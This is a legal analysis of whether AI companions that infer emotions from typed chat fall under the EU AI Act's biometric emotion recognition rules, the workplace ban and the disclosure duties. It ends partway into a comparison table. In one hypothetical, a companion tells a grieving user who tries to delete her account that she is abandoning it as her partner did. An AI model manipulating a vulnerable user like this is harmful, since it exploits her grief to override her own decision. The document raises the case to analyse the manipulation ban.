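# Text-based emotion inference by AI companions and the EU AI Act's biometric definition

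## AI companions, emotion inference and the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to have a continuing personal relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or confidant. In *AI Companions for Mental Health*, the legal scholars Gennari and Palmieri (2026) single out two traits of companions: they adapt to the user's preferences and situation, and they engage the user, in that they can start conversations and respond on an emotional level. Their examples include apps sold for companionship (such as Replika), well-being apps that track moods, and general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which some people use as a confidant although its maker never advertised it as one.

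A chatbot that responds on an emotional level needs some estimate of what the user feels. Emotion inference means drawing a conclusion about what a person feels from data about them, such as their face on camera, tone of voice or pulse. In a typed chat, the data is mostly words.

The European Union regulates emotion inference in its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices, imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves most of the rest unregulated. Emotion recognition appears in all three regulated groups. But the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as facial images or voice recordings, and a companion that reads typed messages might not use any.

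### How a companion infers emotion from typed words

If a user types "I'm fine, I just haven't slept since he left," a companion may infer grief, switch to a gentler tone and store the inference. Developers can build this behaviour in several ways, and one product can combine them.

The most explicit way to infer emotion from text is to use a classifier, a separate and usually small model that only labels messages. Developers train it on messages that people have marked with labels such as sad, angry, amused or neutral. For each new message, it produces a score per label, and the scores add up to one. The user's sentence might get 0.6 for sadness and 0.25 for neutral (because of "I'm fine"), with the rest spread over other labels. The software then takes the top label, or acts only when a score passes a threshold set by the developer. It can pass the label to the model that writes the reply,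 with an instruction to be gentle. This is a form of sentiment analysis, the use of software to classify the attitude or emotion in a text. The label is recorded, so an engineer can open the log and find the word "sadness" beside the message.

A large language model can also respond to a user's emotion without labelling it. It writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing at each step which continuations are likely given the conversation so far. In the text it learned from, a message like the user's precedes sympathy far more often than congratulations, and further training on replies that people rated highly strengthens the pattern. The user's probable grief therefore makes the reply sympathetic through the model's internal numbers, even though no database records the word "grief". To show that the system had inferred grief, someone would have to argue from the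 reply or examine the model's internals.

A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so companion makers add a store of notes. During or after a chat, the software prompts a model to summarise what is worth keeping and saves a few lines to the user's account, such as "partner left recently, sleeping badly, grieving". At the next session, it retrieves the relevant lines and gives them to the model before the model replies, so a companion can ask on Tuesday about Sunday's bad night. Gennari and Palmieri list persistent memory among the usual features of apps built for companionship. The saved note turns an implicit inference into a written record about a person, which outlasts the message and may be wrong. For example, the "he" who left could be a son who has moved away to university rather than a partner.

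### The definition of an emotion recognition system

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system "for the purpose of identifying ..." of people "on the basis of their biometric data". A system must meet every part of this definition.

The Act does not define "purpose" separately, but Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a companion has a mood classifier and is advertised as knowing how its user feels, a regulator has plenty of evidence that it is intended to infer emotions. There is much less evidence for a general chatbot that picks up on sadness while composing a reply. Gennari and Palmieri criticise EU medical device law for relying on the maker's declared purpose, since a companion's real function may emerge only through use. The same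 criticism would apply to emotion recognition if authorities looked only at what the company had declared.

Recital 18 of the Act gives examples of what counts as an emotion. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles. They guide interpretation but impose no duties themselves.) The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, lists happiness, sadness, anger, shame and several others. Grief is not among them, but the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, and grief is close enough to sadness that leaving it out would be strange. The recital excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue. A companion that concludes from "haven't slept" that the user is exhausted has therefore detected a physical state, while one that concludes from the same sentence that the user is grieving has inferred an emotion.

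The same recital excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions from emotion recognition, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. Its examples are a frown, a smile, a hand movement, a raised voice and a whisper, all of which are physical rather than written.

That leaves biometric data, which Article 3(34) defines as "personal data resulting from specific technical processing" relating to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". The Act's examples are facial images and fingerprint data. A camera feed that software has analysed for facial movements easily fits this definition, but a typed sentence does not obviously fit. Typing is a behaviour, though, so the word "behavioural" leaves room for argument.

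### The ban, the high-risk listing and the duty to inform

Article 5(1)(f), the strictest of the rules, bans AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for "medical or safety reasons". The ban covers selling such a system for that purpose as well as using it.

Point (f) contains neither the term "emotion recognition system" nor the word "biometric", whereas the next point in the list, on biometric categorisation, refers expressly to biometric data. Point (f) also omits intentions, which the definition of an emotion recognition system includes. Read alone, the ban could cover emotions inferred from any data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as a ban on "emotion recognition systems" at work and in education,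 a term whose definition requires biometric data.

The high-risk rule is in Annex III, which lists uses that the Act permits under conditions. Point 1(c), under the heading of biometrics, covers "AI systems intended to be used for emotion recognition", as quoted by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The guide to the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists the main duties for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, adequate accuracy and cybersecurity, and a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. The European Commission considers every emotion recognition system high-risk unless the workplace and education ban already covers it.

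Article 50(3) imposes a lighter duty: deployers of an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it that it is operating. According to the European Commission, this duty covers everyone exposed, including children, whether the analysis happens live or afterwards. Deployers must inform people by their first interaction or exposure. They need not explain why the system is running, although data protection law may require that separately. The Commission's example is a pop-up before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. The duty does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

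### Providers and deployers

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for a fee or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". A provider in California that offers its companion in the EU has the same duties as one in Berlin.

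The company behind a companion app is its provider. If another firm made the underlying language model, the company is still the provider as long as it has built its own system on that model and sells the system under its own name. Someone who tells the companion about a sleepless week is not a deployer, because the use is personal. An employer that licensed the companion for its staff would be a deployer, as would a university that offered it to students.

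The deployer is harder to identify when a private person uses a companion at home, which matters because Article 50(3) binds only deployers. The European Commission explains "authority" as responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is actually used, and accepts that one company can be both provider and deployer. A company that runs the companion on its own servers and decides what to infer and remember seems to fit both roles. However, the Commission's example of a company with both roles is one that builds a generator in-house and uses it to make deep fakes, which is quite different from offering a consumer app. If the company were only a provider, nobody would owe the home user an Article 50(3) notice, whatever data the companion used.

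### Dates and the 2026 amendment

The rules start at different times, and the EU has already moved one of the dates.

| Provision | Effect | Who it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | Anyone who sells or uses the system for this | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(3) | Duty to inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
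| Annex III, point 1(c) | High-risk duties for emotion recognition | Mainly providers, some duties for deployers | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them by sixteen months, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

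For existing products, the delay may last longer than sixteen months. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) Companion makers update their products constantly, so whether the duties apply to an existing high-risk companion will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

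The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the substance of the emotion rules. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the definitions in Articles 3(34) and 3(39) or to the ban in Article 5(1)(f). Lawmakers did amend Article 5, but to add bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. In Article 50, the amendment replaces only paragraph 7, on codes of practice, and it does not change Annex III. Lawmakers kept the biometric definition in 2026, when companions were already in wide use, but this is weak evidence of what they wanted because the amendment was mainly about simplification and deadlines.

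### Who decides what the words mean

Companies rely on Commission guidelines for much of the detail. The Commission published guidelines on the banned practices on 4 February 2025, and *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as non-binding. The July 2026 guidelines on transparency refer readers to other guidelines for a detailed account of what an emotion recognition system is. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, has a section devoted to that account.

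None of these documents is law. The European Commission states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could therefore rule against a company that followed the guidelines, or in favour of one that ignored them.

The Commission's guidelines on banned practices are non-binding, but according to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they bind the Commission in its own application of the law unless it can justify a departure. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive power to enforce the Act for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission would therefore usually supervise a companion from a large AI laboratory, while a national authority would usually supervise one from a start-up that builds on another firm's model. If the AI Office fined a companion's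 provider, the provider could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which could then rule on the meaning of "biometric data".

When a user types that they haven't slept since he left, the companion infers an emotion from that sentence, acts on it and keeps a record. Which of the AI Act's emotion recognition rules apply to the companion depends almost entirely on whether typed words are biometric data.

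## Whether chat messages count as biometric data

The message "I'm fine, I just haven't slept since he left" counts as biometric data only if it meets every part of the definition in Article 3(34). It is personal data, and an AI companion arguably puts it through "specific technical processing". The main dispute is whether it relates to a behavioural characteristic.

### The definition applied to one message

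The Act uses the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *EU law and emotion data*, Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) describe a case that may fall outside this definition, in which a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London chose adverts by the age, gender and mood of passers-by without identifying them. By contrast, the user of an AI companion has an account and may have confided in the companion for months, so the message, the label "sadness" and the saved note are all personal data.

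The Act does not define "specific technical processing". In an ordinary biometric system, a sensor captures a bodily feature and software turns it into a template, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes as a mathematical representation of a person's salient features. A language model also turns its input into numbers, by splitting the message into tokens and representing each one as a long list of values. Anyone who wanted to exclude chat messages on this ground would have to explain why that processing is not specific enough.

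An emotion recognition system infers emotions *on the basis of* biometric data, so the biometric data has to exist before the inference. The label "sadness" results from technical processing, but it cannot be the data from which it is inferred. If anything here is biometric, it is the message or the numbers that the model computes from it.

To count as biometric data, the message must relate to a physical, physiological or behavioural characteristic. It contains nothing physical, such as a face or a fingerprint. On a very literal reading, "I just haven't slept" might qualify because it describes the user's physiological state, but the user reported the bad nights and no device measured them. The GDPR's recital on health data covers information about a person's physiological state "independent of its source", as Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga quote it, so the sentence may well be health data.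 Article 3(34) has no such phrase, and both of its examples come directly from the body.

Grief is a psychological state, but Article 3(34) does not mention psychological characteristics. The next definition, which covers biometric identification and is reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists "psychological human features" alongside physical, physiological and behavioural ones. Lawmakers may have left "psychological" out of Article 3(34) on purpose. However, biometric identification works by comparing biometric data, so the longer list seems to assume that psychological features can produce such data. The mismatch could also be careless drafting, so it is weak evidence either way.

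The remaining question is whether chat messages count as behavioural characteristics. The recital on biometric identification, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives examples of biometric features: face, eye movement, body shape, voice, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), gait, posture, heart rate, blood pressure, odour and keystroke characteristics. A device could record all of these without processing the meaning of any words. The words "such as" leave the list open, but writing style and word choice would be unlike anything on it.

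### Why the Act's definition is wider than the GDPR's

The GDPR defines biometric data in nearly the same words as the AI Act, but it also requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. A camera system that infers frustration from a player's face can therefore use biometric data under the AI Act even if it could never identify that player.

The condition makes a large difference to emotion inference. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga argue that the GDPR's special protection for biometric data does not cover software that infers a job candidate's feelings from facial expressions, because the employer identifies the candidate by other means, such as a name. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a similar result in Hungary, where the data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had broken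 the GDPR by analysing emotions in voices, but treated the voice data as ordinary personal data.

The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the AI Act's definition of biometric data can differ so much from the GDPR's. Under Recital 14 of the Act, biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's concept, and to the think tank, the European Commission appears to have disregarded this in its 2025 guidelines on banned practices. If the recital made the GDPR's identification condition apply to the Act, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban. The Commission, however, cites the same recital in its 2026 draft to conclude that the Act covers biometric data used for purposes other than identification.

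The Commission's argument is stronger. "In the light of" is weaker than "identical to", a recital cannot restore words that lawmakers left out of an article, and a definition of emotion recognition that depended on identifying people would exclude much of what it was meant to cover. The stricter reading would not bring chat messages into the definition, since it only adds a condition. Oddly, under that reading, writing style might meet the GDPR condition where a smile would not, because style can sometimes identify a person and a smile usually cannot.

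### The Commission's line between typing and text

In paragraph 251 of the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* (February 2025 version), the European Commission states that a system that infers emotions from written text, by its content or by sentiment analysis, does not use biometric data, whereas one that infers them from keystrokes ("way of typing") does.

The European Commission repeats the pair of examples after paragraph 124 of its draft high-risk guidelines of 19 May 2026. It changes "written text" to "typed text" and adds stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, to the non-biometric methods, alongside content and sentiment analysis. Although this is only a consultation draft, the Commission already applies its examples to the Article 50(3) duty in the July 2026 transparency guidelines.

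One sentence can produce both biometric and non-biometric data. Suppose the user types "I'm fine" quickly, stops for eight seconds, and deletes two attempts before finishing with "since he left". The message that reaches the companion's server doesn't include the typing speed, the pause or the deleted attempts. To use the hesitation, the app would have to record when the user pressed and released each key, and an emotion inferred from that record would rest on biometric data. The draft also treats keystrokes as biometric data when a company uses them to guess a customer's gender or age group, although neither guess identifies anyone.

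### From "a certain article" to a conversation

Both versions of the text example concern a system used "to define the style or the tone of a certain article", which is a strange choice for rules about people's feelings. Under the Act's definition, an emotion recognition system must identify or infer the emotions of natural persons. A newspaper that checks whether an editorial sounds angry may not care whether its writer was angry, so its tool might fall outside the definition even if text were biometric. A companion that responds to grief, however, is dealing with the feelings of the person typing.

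The Commission's reasoning seems to apply to companions despite that difference. The reason it gives is that the system in its example is "not based on biometric data", which is a point about the input, and the words in a chat are the same kind of input as the words in an article. Nothing in Article 3(34) makes data biometric because of what a company later does with it, especially now that the identification condition is gone.

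Other passages also suggest that typed chat is not biometric data. Under the European Commission's draft, a content moderation tool that scans people's posts does not use biometric data, even where the posts may reveal political opinions. The draft's paragraph on companions mentions voice and video calls as possible sources of biometric data, but not typed chat. Commentators have also read the exclusion broadly. In *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the law firm CMS describes the exclusion as covering emotions inferred from "written text", without mentioning an article. The Future of Privacy Forum does the same.

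The European Commission's 2025 guidelines discuss systems aimed at customers in paragraph 266, which refers to emotion recognition based on "voice messages of customers" and gives "chat messages" as an example in brackets. The paragraph covers systems "whether based on biometric data or not", so it does not settle whether chat messages are biometric data.

A court could also distinguish chat messages from articles by how they are written. An author plans and edits an article, while a message sent at three in the morning, full of typos and broken off halfway, looks much more like behaviour. This difference is a reason to doubt that the article example settles the matter, but the court would still have to explain why the words themselves count as biometric data.

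### Harder inputs

AI companions increasingly take in more than typed words. The table shows whether an emotion inferred from each of seven inputs would be based on biometric data under the Act's definition. It separates the Commission's own answers from inferences drawn from its examples.

| Input | Biometric data? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | No | Commission for an article's tone; inferred for a conversation |
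| Typing speed and pauses | Yes, if the app records keystroke timing | Commission |
| Stylometry | No | Commission for an article's tone, in the 2026 draft only; inferred for a conversation |
| Emoji | Probably not | Inferred: the user picks a symbol, as with a word |
| Dictated message turned into text | Probably not, if only the words remain | Inferred |
| Voice call | Yes, if the system analyses the sound of the voice | Commission |
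| Text combined with heart rate | Yes, if heart rate feeds the emotion inference | Commission for heart rate; inferred for the combination |

Some of these answers depend on small design choices. The gap between two messages is a kind of pause, but a user who takes an hour to reply may have been at lunch. The 2026 draft refers to "rhythmic timings" of repeated motions, which fits the milliseconds between keystrokes much better than the hour between messages. A crying-face emoji chosen from a menu is content, but an animated one that copies the user's expression through the camera would need facial data.

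Dictated messages are harder to classify than typed ones, but a plain transcript belongs with typed text because it doesn't record how the words were spoken. Someone could argue that any emotion inferred from the transcript rests indirectly on biometric data, since the phone analyses the user's voice to produce the words. But typed text also begins as finger movements on a keyboard, so by that reasoning it would be biometric too, and the Commission's distinction between text and keystrokes would disappear.

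Some companions transcribe a voice call and respond only to the transcript, so the call amounts to a series of dictated messages. Others feed the audio into the model, so a trembling voice can change the reply. The European Commission's closest example is call-centre software that analyses tone, pitch and volume to detect whether a customer is angry. This software plainly counts as emotion recognition because its purpose is to infer emotions. A general voice assistant that responds to a trembling voice also uses biometric data, but it would still raise the question of whether its purpose is to infer emotions.

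Another of the draft's examples is a smartwatch that uses heart rate to monitor its wearer's mood and suggests ways to improve it. The European Commission considers this emotion recognition even if only the wearer sees the result. Adding text should not change this, because the definition does not require an inference to rest *solely* on biometric data. Under the draft, authorities should also assess linked components as one system, so a provider could not avoid the definition by putting the heart-rate analysis in a separate module. If the companion used the watch data only to count steps, and not to infer emotions, it would still be inferring emotions from text alone.

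### Is writing a behaviour?

The argument for treating text as biometric starts from Article 3(34) of the Act, which refers to "behavioural characteristics" without restricting them to movements. Writing is a behaviour, and people write in characteristic ways. The Act does not require identification, so a user's messages could count even if the company could not recognise the user by their writing.

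Blueskeye AI's *Hot Take* (2026) argues that transcripts are biometric data because one can derive a person's behavioural characteristics from them. The company sells emotion-sensing technology, and the post's writer is a computer scientist with more than twenty years in the field who says he is not a lawyer. He points out that a transcript can preserve hesitations, repetitions and grammatical mistakes. Richer transcripts add the start and end time of each word, which reveals speech rate and pauses, and may note laughter, coughing or unusual pitch. He accepts that using a transcript for automatic note-taking would remain low-risk, but concludes that sentiment analysis of transcripts would be high-risk.

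He is probably right about rich transcripts. Word timings and notes on pitch are measurements of a voice, even when stored as text. His claim that a transcript keeps much, "if not all", of the information in the voice is much less convincing for plain transcripts. "I'm fine, I just haven't slept since he left" reads the same whether the user sobbed, mumbled or typed it.

In paragraph 123 of the draft, the European Commission describes behavioural biometrics in general terms as monitoring the distinctive characteristics of "movements, gestures, and motor-skills" while someone performs a task. Its examples include signatures, gait, voice, click patterns and keystrokes. In a handwritten letter, the way the writer forms the characters is a motor skill, but the news in the letter is not. On this account, the running example contains no behavioural biometrics unless the companion also records how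 the user typed it.

This description comes from the Commission, not the Act, so a court could reject it. The draft draws partly on material from the Biometrics Institute, a membership organisation for the field. The description also doesn't fit all the behavioural examples listed, since they include heartbeats and electrical activity in the brain, which are not really gestures. Still, there is good reason for some limit of this kind. If everything a person does were a behavioural characteristic, a shopping history or a playlist would become biometric data as soon as software analysed it, and the word "biometric" would exclude almost nothing.

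Stylometry is the hardest case for that limit. It measures mostly unnoticed writing habits, such as how often people use "but", how long their sentences run and where they put commas. These habits can be distinctive enough to reveal who wrote an anonymous text. A companion could also use them to infer emotion. If a user who normally writes long, carefully punctuated messages switches to fragments without capitals, the change may suggest distress, regardless of the content. This is much closer to gait analysis than to reading. The Commission's 2026 draft nevertheless groups stylometry with text, with no explanation beyond its general account of behavioural biometrics. For stylometry, the distinction depends entirely on reading "biometric" to require a measurement of the body in action, which is a reasonable reading.

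### The abandoned term "biometric-based data"

The Act might have had a wider definition. The Commission's original proposal contained six definitions related to biometrics, according to *Biometrics under the EU AI Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position added three more, including one for "biometric-based data". Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga quote it as data resulting from specific technical processing relating to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioral signals". Parliament's definition of emotion recognition systems covered the use of either biometric or biometric-based data to infer "thoughts" and "states of mind" as well as emotions and intentions.

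The term "biometric-based data" did not survive the negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The adopted definition of an emotion recognition system refers only to biometric data, and it omits thoughts and states of mind. The idea behind the term may have survived, however, because the adopted definition of biometric data is close to Parliament's definition of biometric-based data. Neither has an identification condition. The main differences are that the adopted definition requires personal data and uses "characteristics" where Parliament used "signals". Lawmakers may have dropped the separate term because the new definition of biometric data made it unnecessary. The adopted wording is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

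It is unclear whether Parliament meant its definition of emotion recognition to cover text. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga thought the definition "very broad" and arguably wide enough for all the methods in a technical survey that included text sentiment analysis. However, they did not explain how a typed sentence would count as a behavioural signal, and the examples they report from Parliament's recital are facial expressions, movements, pulse frequency and voice. The disappearance of "biometric-based data" is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers deliberately excluded typed text, which they may never have considered.

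## Which AI Act rules a text-only companion escapes and which still apply

If typed words are not biometric data, a companion that reads only text is not an emotion recognition system, so the high-risk rules for emotion recognition and the Article 50(3) notice requirement don't apply to it. It is less clearly exempt from the ban in Article 5(1)(f), because the ban's wording doesn't mention emotion recognition systems.

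### The ban at work and in education

The ban on emotion inference covers only workplaces and educational institutions, so a companion used privately at home would not breach it, even by inferring grief from a sob on a voice call. An employee who opens the same app at lunch is physically at work, but this would be hard to call workplace use because the employer has no part in the inference.

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) matters when an institution supplies the chatbot. An employer might give staff a wellbeing chatbot that scores each conversation for stress, or a school might use a tutoring chatbot that infers frustration from what pupils type. Whether either is legal may depend on whether the ban covers text.

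Read literally, the ban in Article 5(1)(f) covers emotion inference from text, since it sets no limit on the data used. Lawmakers used the defined term "emotion recognition system" in Article 50(3) and the words "biometric data" in the next ban, point (g), so leaving both out of point (f) looks deliberate.

The European Commission instead treats the ban and the high-risk listing as two levels of one category. Under its May 2026 draft, an emotion recognition system that is exempt from the ban, for instance because an employer uses it for safety reasons, is high-risk. On this reading, the biometric limit in Article 3(39) applies to the ban too, so neither the ban nor the listing covers a system that analyses only text.

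Recital 44 of the Act, which explains the ban, is the best support for the Commission's view that the ban covers only inference from biometric data, but its wording is inconsistent. It states that systems inferring emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data" can be discriminatory and intrusive, and that employers and schools hold power over the people concerned. But its conclusion, that systems intended "to detect the emotional state of individuals" in those settings should be banned, does not mention biometric data and, read alone, contains no such limit.

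There is some tension in the Commission's position. It relies on the absence of the GDPR's identification condition when it interprets "biometric data", but it reads a biometric data requirement into the ban, although the ban's text doesn't contain one either. The recital's concern about power also applies to text, since an employee can't refuse the company's chatbot any more easily than its camera.

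Still, the literal reading has awkward results. A text tool that inferred stress would be illegal in an office but free of every emotion rule elsewhere, with no high-risk level in between. An employer that ran sentiment analysis on signed staff surveys might break the law. Breaches of the ban also carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and courts are reluctant to punish companies when the law is unclear. The Court of Justice would probably side with the Commission, but an employer that relies on this takes a risk, because the article's plain wording supports the literal reading.

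If the Court took the literal reading, the exception for "medical or safety reasons" would probably not cover the wellbeing chatbot. Recital 44 gives therapeutic systems as an example of what the exception allows, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices interpret the exception narrowly and exclude general monitoring of stress at work from it.

### High-risk status and paragraph 173

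The European Commission states in paragraph 173 of the May 2026 draft that "language-based AI social companions are not specifically classified as high-risk". It adds that some might still be high-risk if their providers intend them to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as voice or video calls.

The paragraph cites point 1(b) of Annex III for this, almost certainly by mistake. Point 1(b) covers biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity or religion. Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition, which the paragraph's section is about.

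The Commission may correct the reference, or make wider changes, in the final version. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, gives the end of 2026 as the expected date. As of early December, the May draft still appears to be the latest text. National authorities will probably use the guidelines as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum also discussed AI companions and AI agents in November as possible topics for its advice.

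A text-only companion can still be high-risk for reasons unrelated to emotion recognition. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, whatever data they use, so the wellbeing chatbot would very likely be high-risk if its stress scores went to managers for use in appraisals. A tutor that assesses what pupils have learned could fall under point 3(b). A companion sold as a treatment for depression might be a medical device, which a separate rule in the Act makes high-risk if it needs an outside conformity assessment. None of these rules affects an ordinary companion app sold for friendship.

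### When emotion inference is a companion's purpose

Taking voice calls does not by itself make a companion high-risk. Point 1(c) covers systems "intended to be used" for emotion recognition. The European Commission takes that phrase to mean the purpose the provider defines, which the provider must assess before launch.

In its draft on general principles, the European Commission looks at the provider's whole presentation of the product. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out emotion recognition in the terms of service won't help if the adverts promote it.

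A voice companion advertised as able to detect sadness in its user's voice is therefore an easy case. The difficult case is a companion that is advertised only as "a friend who listens" but is built on a speech model that happens to respond more gently to a trembling voice.

The argument for including emotion inference is that noticing distress is a large part of what the provider sells, and a companion that missed it would be a poor product. The inference is also feasible and foreseeable, and the provider has not excluded it.

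The argument against classifying this companion as high-risk is that nobody uses it to find out what the user feels, and the inference is a by-product of writing a suitable reply. If a foreseeable inference were enough, almost every modern voice assistant would be high-risk, whereas paragraph 173 suggests that companions would be high-risk only "in certain cases". The Commission's two draft texts are hard to reconcile on this point, and it should explain in the final version which one prevails.

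A speech model without explicit emotion labels could still count as inferring emotions. The European Commission distinguishes identifying an emotion, by matching a voice or face to one already programmed into the system, from inferring one, which includes methods that learn from data. But in the same paragraph, the Commission describes identifying as generally a prerequisite for inferring, which doesn't fit a model that never singles out an emotion.

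A workable test would look at what the companion does with the emotion it infers. If it saves a note that the user "sounded tearful" or displays a weekly mood chart, emotion is one of its outputs, and the provider would struggle to call that incidental. The case for high-risk status is much weaker if a trembling voice changes only the companion's next sentence. The Commission has not proposed this test, but an authority could inspect the evidence it relies on.

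If emotion recognition is one of a companion's purposes, the provider is unlikely to qualify for an exemption. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people. A companion that keeps notes on one person's moods almost certainly profiles that person.

### The Article 50(3) notice

A voice companion that counts as an emotion recognition system must already come with a notice, although the high-risk duties have not started yet. According to the European Commission, older products need the notice now too, because the exemption for existing high-risk systems, which lasts until their design changes, does not cover it.

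The Article 50 guidelines rely on the draft high-risk guidelines for what counts as emotion recognition. If the final high-risk guidelines treated typed text differently, the scope of the notice would change too.

A notice as short as "This app analyses your voice to recognise emotions" would probably be enough. Under paragraph 105 of the guidelines, deployers don't have to say whether the system also uses the information for other purposes. Article 50(3) also doesn't require them to list the emotions, give an error rate, say whether the app stores the results or offer a way to refuse. But the European Commission insists that people can easily notice the information, so a line buried in the terms of use would fail.

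A text user therefore does not get the one-sentence notice that Article 50(3) would require. The notice would be useful, since many people may not realise that a companion keeps a record of their moods. But the absence of the high-risk duties matters much more, because they would require the provider to test the system's accuracy, manage its risks and keep logs.

When a companion is used at home, it is unclear who must give even that one-sentence notice, because a private user is not a deployer. The only realistic candidate is the company that runs the app, which controls what the companion infers. The European Commission's example of a pop-up before a computer game also supports treating the company as a deployer. Many people play at home for fun, and if the player counted as the only user, nobody would have to show the pop-up.

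This argument doesn't work for every product, such as an open-source voice companion that someone downloads and runs entirely on a home computer. The developer would have no control over its use, and the user would be acting privately. The developer could still have a provider's duties, but probably nobody would have to give an Article 50(3) notice.

### What still applies to typed chat

Article 50(1) applies to text companions in full. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission lists AI companions as an example and counts written text as a form of interaction. This duty falls on providers, so the uncertainty about deployers doesn't affect it.

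The Act makes an exception to its disclosure duty where it is obvious that the other party is an AI system. The Commission would limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt", and it would not let a provider rely on it where the public can use the system and the fact is less obvious to children or other vulnerable users. The provider of a consumer companion that has a human name and a face and remembers past conversations would be unwise to depend on the exception, even if the app is advertised as an AI companion.

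The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough for most systems. But it says companions are likely to need periodic reminders because users may form emotional attachments or become dependent, and it cites emotional distress as another reason. The companion must also disclose that it is AI when a user asks or when the conversation suggests the user is confused. The reminders are the Commission's interpretation, as the Act itself requires the information only by the first interaction. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small firms).

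But Article 50(1) is about whether users know that a companion is AI. A user can know this and still have no idea that the companion has saved the word "grieving" to their account.

The Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability also apply, whatever data a companion uses. They concern what a system does to people, so inferring an emotion is not enough to breach them.

Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when they aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

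Suppose the user who hasn't slept since he left tries to delete her account. The companion has inferred that she is grieving, and it replies that she is now abandoning it just as he abandoned her. This looks manipulative, and if she stays because of it, it has probably changed her decision. Significant harm is harder to show, since another month's subscription is unlikely to qualify. The case would be much stronger if months of such replies led her to drop her friends or stop treatment. Under Recital 29 of the Act, harm can build up over time, and the company need not have intended it. Someone would still have to prove that the replies caused the harm, which is difficult when a person was already grieving.

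Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a person's vulnerability to materially distort their behaviour, even without a manipulative technique, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The vulnerability must result from age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". A lonely fourteen-year-old is covered because of age, and an adult with long-term depression may be covered because of disability. A healthy adult whose partner has just left fits none of these categories well. Recital 29's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, which are quite different from a breakup. The ban therefore does not clearly cover people who are vulnerable only because of their emotional state, which is what a companion is best placed to detect.

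### Three chatbots compared

The table shows how these rules apply to a companion used privately through text, the same companion with voice calls, and an employer's text chatbot for staff wellbeing. Its entries are based on the assumption that typed text is not biometric data.

| Rule | Private text companion | Same companion with voice | Employer's text chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
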